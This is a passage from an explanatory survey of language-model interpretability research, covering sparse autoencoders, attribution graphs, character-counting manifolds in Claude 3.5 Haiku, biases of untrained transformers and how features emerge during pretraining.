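where Ŵ_i is *W_i* scaled to length one. In the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension for each of the three features. They suspected that such neat shapes were partly peculiar to their small networks. But large models have even more room for superposition. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so a great many features can coexist with little interference between any two.

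Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. It also means researchers can't find the features by looking at the numbers in a hidden state one by one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list of directions from the hidden states alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a version with two layers. The encoder computes the strength of each feature *i* from the hidden state:

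f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of feature directions *d_i*, plus a constant vector *c*:

ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i·d_i

Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *d* and *c* to minimise, on average over many hidden states,

|h − ĥ|² + λ·Σ_i f_i·|d_i|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Without the factor |d_i|, training could shrink this penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

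In the triangle example, the penalty favours the correct dictionary. A dictionary that contains *W₂* can rebuild the state (−0.5, 0.87) from one feature of strength 1. A dictionary of horizontal and vertical directions needs two features, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37 times as large.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. For a single feature with a direction of length one and a true strength *a*, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where f is the estimated strength. This loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes this underestimation, known as shrinkage, as a significant handicap.

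Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model proposes what they have in common. To test the labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well passages that activated a feature fitted its label. They also fixed the feature at an artificially high or low strength, a technique called steering, and checked whether the model's output changed as they expected from the label. It is harder to test whether a feature responds every time its concept occurs, because nobody has an unbiased collection of all such passages.

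Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which property to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that meant "black has a piece here" or "white has a piece here", and it was unclear whether the model represented the board linearly. The model turned out to represent each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

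### What the method found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first used the method on a one-layer model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on hidden states from halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

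The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

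Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The model predicted an error message when Templeton and colleagues raised the feature's activation on correct code, and when they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. Such results are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that changing a feature affects the model's behaviour in contexts other than those that suggested the feature's label.

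Directions for related concepts were also closer together. Features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco were close to the bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still.

The dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in text. A dictionary with *N* working features had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that made up slightly less than 1/*N* of the training data. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion working features. Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger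 than the set they had found, and that finding the rest with the same method would take more computation than training the model had taken.

A feature can be active but have little effect on the model's output, just as a probe can find information that the model does not use. Templeton and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", switched off each active feature in turn, and measured the effect on the model's prediction of "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Features for Kobe Bryant, California and capitals were among the most influential, although the California feature ranked 97th by activity.

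### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace a model's steps on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in four stages:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLPs compute. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
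2. For the chosen prompt, they keep the model's original attention weights and add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is just the first feature's strength times a weight, and the contributions add up to the later feature's total input.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour.

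Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that the state is Texas.

The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the stronger one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas features and that group made "Austin" a more likely output. The weaker route ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

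Because the graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "name a capital" features almost unchanged, and made the model answer with other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

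Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of planning when the model wrote poems. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. This is stronger evidence than the earlier probe results on planning, because changing the planned word changed the text that led up to it.

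The researchers who used attribution graphs estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model produced the same most likely token as the original model on 50 per cent of test prompts. Even when a transcoder gives the same answer, it may reach it by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues predicted the effects of changing a feature fairly well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

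Fixing the attention weights leaves out an important part of the computation, which is how attention heads select tokens. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that induction heads find the earlier token because "Aunt" precedes it. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds these explanations to the graphs, according to the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

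### How a model counts the characters in a line

The most complete explanation from this line of work covers a simple task, predicting line breaks in fixed-width text. In such text, which includes old emails and court rulings, each line ends before it exceeds a certain number of characters. If the limit is 50, the current line has 42 characters, and the next piece of text, " aluminum.", has ten, the model should predict a line break. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the limit, the current count and the length of the next word.

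Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They first tried probes and interventions without an attribution graph, and made little progress because they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. An attribution graph then led them to ten features that respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

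The ranges overlap because the features are pieces of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a curve that resembles a helix.

A linear probe would not have revealed this curve. One such probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5 per cent of the variance. That close a fit suggests that the model stores the count along a straight line, but a curve that rises steadily in one direction can produce it too. A spiral staircase, for example, rises steadily as it turns, so the height of a point on it doesn't show that the stairs turn.

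The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct in only a few dimensions, using vectors of similar length. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either steps too small to distinguish from noise or vectors of very different lengths. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

It also lets the model compare the count with the limit. In a simplified version with a circle instead of the real curve, a count of *i* characters sits at the angle θi and a limit of *k* characters at θk. The dot product of the two vectors is cos(θ(k − i)), which is largest when the line is exactly full. An attention head can rotate one set of vectors before taking the dot product, which gives

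cos(θ(k − i − r))

This is largest when *r* characters remain, whatever the limit is. With single numbers instead of angles, the head could only compute something like i × k, which keeps growing and does not peak when *r* characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this, each with a different offset. When few characters remain, such a head attends to the previous line break. One head gives almost the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the summed outputs of three heads distinguish all the values. Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random position before a line break above a random other position 91 per cent of the time.

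Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They estimate the number of tokens since the break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer already predict the character count with an R² of 0.93.

Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space from an early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the stored count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit.

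The result counts against a simple reading of the strong linear hypothesis, since this quantity isn't a single direction. One could defend the hypothesis by pointing out that the ten features are directions and their sums approximate the curve well, but then the features are no longer separate concepts. Someone who read the list of features without the geometry would see ten vaguely similar detectors and miss that together they form a single counter.

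It isn't yet clear how common such curves are. Gurnee and colleagues cite similar shapes for colours, dates and years. Bassi and Tomar tested four other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They found comparable curves where the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens. The arrangements were higher-dimensional or incoherent when the model had to combine information across positions or extract the quantity from meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

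### Faults of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can have a low loss even if its features don't match the concepts the model uses. Suppose a model stores a text's language along one of three directions and its topic along one of three others, all at right angles. A hidden state for a French recipe is then "French" plus "cooking", each with strength 1. If the autoencoder's features are those six directions, the sparsity penalty for this state is the sum of the two strengths, 2. With a single feature for "French cooking", the penalty is only 1.41, the length of the combined vector. If the autoencoder has room for enough features, training will therefore favor nine combined features, one for each pair of language and topic, over the six that the model uses.

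Researchers have observed this and call it feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so they grouped related features by hand, which is slow and loses information.

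Now suppose the dictionary has room for seven features. It can keep the original six and add "French cooking", but the "French" feature will then not activate on French recipes. This is called feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The label "American cities" would fit nearly every passage that activates such a feature, so checking those passages would probably not reveal the missing cities.

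The seventh feature could have been "German law" or any of the other seven combinations. If all are equally common, the loss is the same, and the random numbers at the start of training determine which one appears. Two dictionaries trained on the same hidden states with different seeds can therefore contain different features, so a feature's presence in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself represents that concept as a unit.

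Researchers can also give a sound feature the wrong label. In arithmetic, where the right answer is easy to check, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected such mistakes to be worse for subtler subjects.

A feature that responds to only one concept may still affect others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders and probes on known properties such as sentiment, tense and subject area in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. Most features responded to only one property, but each property was spread over many features, and steering one feature often changed several properties.

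Finally, part of every hidden state remains unexplained. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left out up to 35 per cent of the variance, but this doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is missing. Even a small unexplained part could matter a great deal, because directions with little variance can be important, as they were in Pythia-1B. In attribution graphs, the unexplained part appears as error nodes, which have effects but no traceable causes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

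## What untrained networks already contain, 2025 to 2026

Features found in a trained network, like probe scores, need to be compared with results from an untrained one. If the same search finds equally convincing features in the untrained network, they aren't evidence of learning. An untrained network has some structure of its own and also preserves much of the structure in the text it processes. This makes the comparison harder than it would be if the network were a blank slate, as researchers long treated it.

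### A favourite token before training

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. One GPT-2-style model, with the same depth and width as GPT-2 small, ranked the same token first in about 6 per cent of sequences. If each of its roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely to be ranked first, the most frequent would come first in about 2 of 2,000 sequences. The observed rate was 58.5 times that.

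The effect was stronger in a larger model and with longer sequences. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, the favourite token ranked first 5.2 per cent of the time after 64 random tokens and 10.2 per cent after 1,024. With another random seed, the same architecture had a different favourite, which ranked first 6.35 per cent of the time after 1,024 tokens. Both versions had the same embeddings and readout, so the difference came from the layers in between.

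A small model built like Meta's LLaMA showed a far weaker preference. Its most favoured token came first in only 6 to 9 of 10,000 sequences (0.06 to 0.09 per cent), and chance alone would usually put some token first in four or five. On these figures, the preference appears strong only in GPT-2-style models, though Li and colleagues describe it as consistent across architectures.

In an earlier result of this kind, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* that an untrained classifier can put every input into the same class, depending on its activation functions, its depth and how the data is prepared.

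### Why the hidden states line up

An untrained model favours one token because its final hidden states point in similar directions whatever the text. In the small GPT-2-style model, the final hidden states for unrelated inputs had an average cosine of 0.46, while random directions would average about zero. The token whose readout row happens to be closest to the shared direction therefore gets a high logit every time. In 76 of 100 untrained models, that token was also the most frequent top prediction.

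The alignment starts in the MLPs. An MLP multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix, applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second random matrix. Suppose the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Before this step, two unrelated hidden states give lists of numbers with random signs, so their dot product averages zero. Afterwards no number is negative, and the dot product has to be positive. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1, ReLU leaves them with a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2. The expected cosine is then

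(1/√(2π))² / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The second random matrix turns the shared positive part into a shared direction that depends only on the random weights, and therefore on the seed. Adding another such block raises the cosine to 0.49, and with enough blocks it approaches 1. With tanh, whose positive and negative halves mirror each other, the cosine stays at zero.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is almost a straight line near zero. Its asymmetry between positive and negative inputs therefore matters only if the inputs are spread out enough. The normalisation step before each MLP gives GELU's inputs a standard deviation of about 0.55, which is enough. Without normalisation, the standard deviation would be about 0.011, and GELU's outputs for positive and negative inputs would be almost symmetric.

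Attention strengthens the alignment by averaging. In an untrained model, each head attends to all available positions about equally, so its output is close to a plain average of *T* vectors. The part that the vectors share survives the averaging, while the parts that differ mostly cancel out. If the vectors have already passed through one ReLU block, the expected cosine between the averages for two unrelated sequences is

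T / (T + π − 1)

This is 1/π again for a single token and 0.98 for 128 tokens. Real layers add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which preserves differences between texts and keeps the cosine much lower. But the formula explains why longer sequences make the preference stronger. It also fits what Li and colleagues found when they tested the model's components separately. The cosine was 0.25 with MLPs alone, essentially zero with attention alone, and 0.46 with both.

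The same reasoning probably explains the LLaMA-style model. Its MLPs multiply each activation by another random projection of the hidden state, and that projection is negative as often as positive. The products average close to zero, so little of the shared positive part remains.

### How a favourite fits with nearly uniform probabilities

An untrained network's predictions are almost uniform, yet one token can still come first one time in ten, because when 50,000 logits lie close together, a token needs only a tiny lead to rank above the rest.

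A rough calculation for the small GPT-2-style model, using the logit standard deviation of 0.55 from the starting-loss calculation, shows how both findings can be true. A cosine of 0.46 means that about 46 per cent of each hidden state's squared length lies along the shared direction. This part gives the favourite a logit about 1.6 above average in every context, and the rest of the hidden state moves that logit up or down by about 0.4. The highest logit in a typical context is about 2.35, so the favourite comes first only when the rest of the hidden state raises its logit unusually far. The estimate is that this happens about 4 per cent of the time, within the measured range of 2.6 to 6.75 per cent. The favourite's average probability is only about 0.009 per cent, less than five times the uniform value.

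The decoder therefore determines whether the preference shows up in generated text. Sampling would pick the preferred token about once in 11,000 tokens, so sampled text is varied nonsense. Greedy decoding would pick it about once in 25 tokens if the model's output acted like random text, and a few other tokens close to the shared direction would also recur. Greedy output of only ten tokens, like Raschka's, can easily contain no repeats.

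### Traces that survive training

Li and colleagues could still detect a model's random seed after training. They started LLaMA-style models from four different seeds and trained them on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. They ran random inputs through each trained model and through the untrained networks. For each pair of networks, they selected the entries of the final hidden state that were highest on average in both, and tested whether these entries rose and fell together from one input to the next. Every trained model correlated with its own untrained network more than chance would predict (p < 0.01). They also compared four trained models with an untrained network from a different seed, and these correlated no more than chance would predict.

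The trace is weak. In a separate training run, the correlations with the model's own starting point were small, and their range overlapped with that for an unrelated model. Li and colleagues also looked at hidden states rather than predictions, because training acts more directly on predictions. Their result therefore doesn't show that a trained model still favours its original token, or that the seed noticeably affects what the model writes.

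The trace may be more useful for identifying a model's origins. The test could still be used to identify a model's descendants after further training on children's stories or computer code, and it linked Llama 2 7B to Code Llama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens. However, Code Llama started from Llama 2's trained weights, so Llama 2 may have learned the pattern they share during its own training.

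Another trace comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on the seed. With random weights, the output of attention at position *i* is roughly an average of *i* unrelated vectors, so its variance is proportional to 1/i. The first position has nothing to average with, so its variance is the largest. In trained models, some heads often put much of their attention on the first token whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Li and colleagues trained a small LLaMA-style model with attention outputs rescaled to even out the variance. The sinks almost disappeared, and perplexity hardly changed. But the rescaling applied throughout training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the different starting state from the effect of rescaling during training.

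### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether sparse autoencoders give different results on trained and random networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they fitted autoencoders to the trained model, to the checkpoint from before training, and to two versions in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. One of these two versions kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, using a new random vector each time a token occurred.

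Llama 3.1 70B generated labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then tested on whether it could use a label to identify if the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models.

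Random weights can produce good scores because they preserve information about which token is at each position. Each token's embedding is a direction, and multiplying by a matrix *W* turns one sum of directions into another:

W(x₁d₁ + x₂d₂) = x₁(Wd₁) + x₂(Wd₂)

If a hidden state was a sum of a few directions before this step, it is still a sum of a few directions afterwards, and an autoencoder can find the new ones. Activation functions complicate this, but in small simulations random MLPs seemed to preserve such sums and sometimes made their outputs easier to describe with few features. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

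Many features in random networks respond to a single token. One in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to "trainers", whether the word meant people or shoes. Another, in a scrambled version, responded to "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The labelling model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, which makes it sound like an abstract concept. But in the trained model, one feature responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

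To capture this difference, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and tended to stay low in random ones. Trained models also had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their labels well, whereas in random models, features that responded to more tokens generally matched their labels less well.

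### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on hidden states from the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B. In two versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let the decoder's feature directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

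The soft-frozen version scored nearly as high as the fully trained one on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). The table gives other results for one design, with about 160 active features per token.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy from one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
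| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well the single most relevant feature sorts texts by properties such as profession, language or topic. Guessing would score 0.50. For the editing score, researchers replace feature strengths at one name with those from another. For example, copying strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

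The soft-frozen result looks damaging, but the constraint is looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose *u*, so a dictionary direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any dictionary direction, but this rules out only an exact match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which shrinks the free part from 0.6 to 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. Even this version is partly learned, and its encoder is trained without any constraint.

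The fully frozen versions, which are closer to random baselines, do worse. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.72. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The single-feature test shows the smallest difference between the versions, probably because some of the 73,728 features will match almost any category by luck.

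Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen versions, with three training runs of each. The trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. Training the whole autoencoder therefore usually helps, although the benefit is small on some of the standard scores.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

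Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial hidden states from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them for each example. The most common feature appeared in about 6 per cent of examples and the rarest in about 3 per million. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number per example.

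All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every example, recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

Part of this gap arises because some features occur far more often than others. The most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature activity, and the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common ones. They could therefore explain much of the variance with correct features and still miss nearly all the rare ones.

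That explanation doesn't work for a second version of the test, in which all features were equally common. The same three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9 per cent, so the examples contained enough information to identify the features. A researcher who saw only the explained variance of the other three designs couldn't have known that their features were wrong. TopK's success didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

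Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. Some features can be real even if the score used to rate them is poor. The best evidence for particular features also doesn't depend on average scores. Swapping Claude's Texas features for California ones changed its answer to "Sacramento", which detectors for single tokens in a random network could not do.

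### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Some tests find large differences between trained and untrained networks. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to Pythia-1B before and after training. Interpretability scores differed only slightly, but the trained model's features were much better at classifying texts. They were also much better at removing gender bias from a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Switching off the features most related to gender should help that classifier recognise the professions in a balanced set. One other measure favoured the untrained model, though the researchers caution that it isn't comparable across models with such different probe accuracy.

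Probes on the untrained model's full hidden states classified texts with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 per cent for the trained model. A probe that scores 84 per cent on a trained model may therefore not be detecting anything the model learned in training.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what a network computes, rather than how its features are labelled, by measuring how features affect one another. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, each with 32 active features per token, and measured how much a small change in each active input feature changed each active output feature. Fewer of these 1,024 effects per token were large in trained Pythia models than in randomised ones, so each output feature depended strongly on fewer input features. The difference was modest with ordinary sparse autoencoders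 and much greater with ones also trained to make these effects sparse.

A more direct test of meaning is whether a network represents words for related things in similar ways. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) took 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and metals, with 50 example tokens each. They looked for entries of the hidden state whose sign, positive or negative, distinguished a category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. In trained models, they found such entries for every category in Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and for 168 of the 171 categories they could test in Mistral 7B. With random weights, they found them for no categories in Qwen or Gemma and for 11 in Mistral.

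They also searched the random networks for groups of words without specifying categories. In 200 attempts per network, they found a single group, which included "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". Random embeddings give "dog" and "cat" unrelated directions. Random layers pull all hidden states towards a shared direction, but they bring "dog" no closer to "cat" than to "treaty".

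## When concepts form during pretraining, 2025 to 2026

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows what training adds, but not when. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint is an unreliable way to find out when a feature forms, because two autoencoders can find different features even in the same hidden states. A feature missing from an early checkpoint's dictionary of features may therefore still exist in the model. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to many checkpoints at once.

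### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token in a large sample of text, they collected the middle layer's hidden state at every checkpoint, *h_t* for checkpoint *t*. The encoder combines all 32 into a single strength for each feature *i*:

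f_i = g(Σ_t e_it·h_t + b_i)

The function *g* sets weak values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state separately:

ĥ_t = c_t + Σ_i f_i·d_it

All checkpoints share the strength *f_i*, but each has its own direction *d_it*, so a feature can keep its identity while its direction and length change between checkpoints.

The length of *d_it*, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the model represents the feature at checkpoint *t*. Suppose a feature for plural subjects has a strength of 2 at "keys", and the model represents plurals at the end of pretraining but not at step 100. With a decoder norm of 1 at both checkpoints, the feature would add a vector of length 2 to both rebuilt states, making the late one more accurate and the early one less accurate. It would also increase the sparsity penalty, which depends on f_i·|d_it| at each checkpoint. Training therefore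 keeps the late norm and shrinks the early one almost to zero.

Ge and colleagues checked this by training a linear probe for each feature and checkpoint to predict from the hidden state whether the feature was active. The probe's loss tended to be higher when the decoder norm was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

### The turning point near step 1,000

Features in the middle layers followed two main patterns. Some existed before training, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These included detectors for single tokens, like those Heap and colleagues found in untrained models. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens or 0.7 per cent of training. Some of these grew abruptly and others gradually, and they reached full strength at many different times. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features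 existed from the start.

Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that appears at step 1,000 has to last almost to the end to reach that figure.

The loss has already fallen steeply by step 1,000, since the model has learned the frequencies of words and word pairs. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. They also summed the dimensionality of all the features, using the measure Elhage and colleagues defined for superposition. The total fell before the turning point and rose after it, which suggests the initial features moved closer together and made room for new ones. RankMe, which measures how spread out the hidden states are, also falls and then rises early in training.

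The direction of a typical feature before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards. It then turned more slowly, and its final direction still resembled the one just after step 1,000. The measured features emerged during training, and their decoder norms were mostly small before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector may be almost random and therefore nearly at right angles to any later one, so the right angle doesn't necessarily mean that the model replaced an old representation with a new one.

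### Simple features tend to come first

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. The 230 previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. The other two types mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They were 827 induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens begins to repeat, and 822 features that respond to a broader context.

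This order makes sense, since an induction head needs information about previous tokens. But in Pythia-1B, strong induction heads exist by step 1,000, long before most of these induction features appear. The crosscoder may explain part of the delay. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found several features for long stretches of repeated text, each active during a different period of training. The number of such features rose from three in the smallest dictionary to eight in the largest, although at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 only one was active. A feature that appears late may therefore have replaced an earlier one with nearly the same meaning.

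Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in timing. The ratings also rely on the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and those passages can be misleading.

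The features behind one ability can also change during training. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three different features contributed most to the right verb at different times. Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt the task, and the model could still do it when only a few dozen were kept.

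### From single words to grammatical categories

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore tracked each feature's effect on the model's choice of verb. They estimated how much the correct verb's advantage over the wrong one would change if the feature's strength were zero. They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

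share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / Σ_s |effect at s|

The table gives the shares for some features of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
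| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments mattered most early in pretraining, while features for grammatical categories mattered more later. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement was already above 90 per cent at 4 billion tokens and hardly changed afterwards, so it would not have revealed the later part of this shift.

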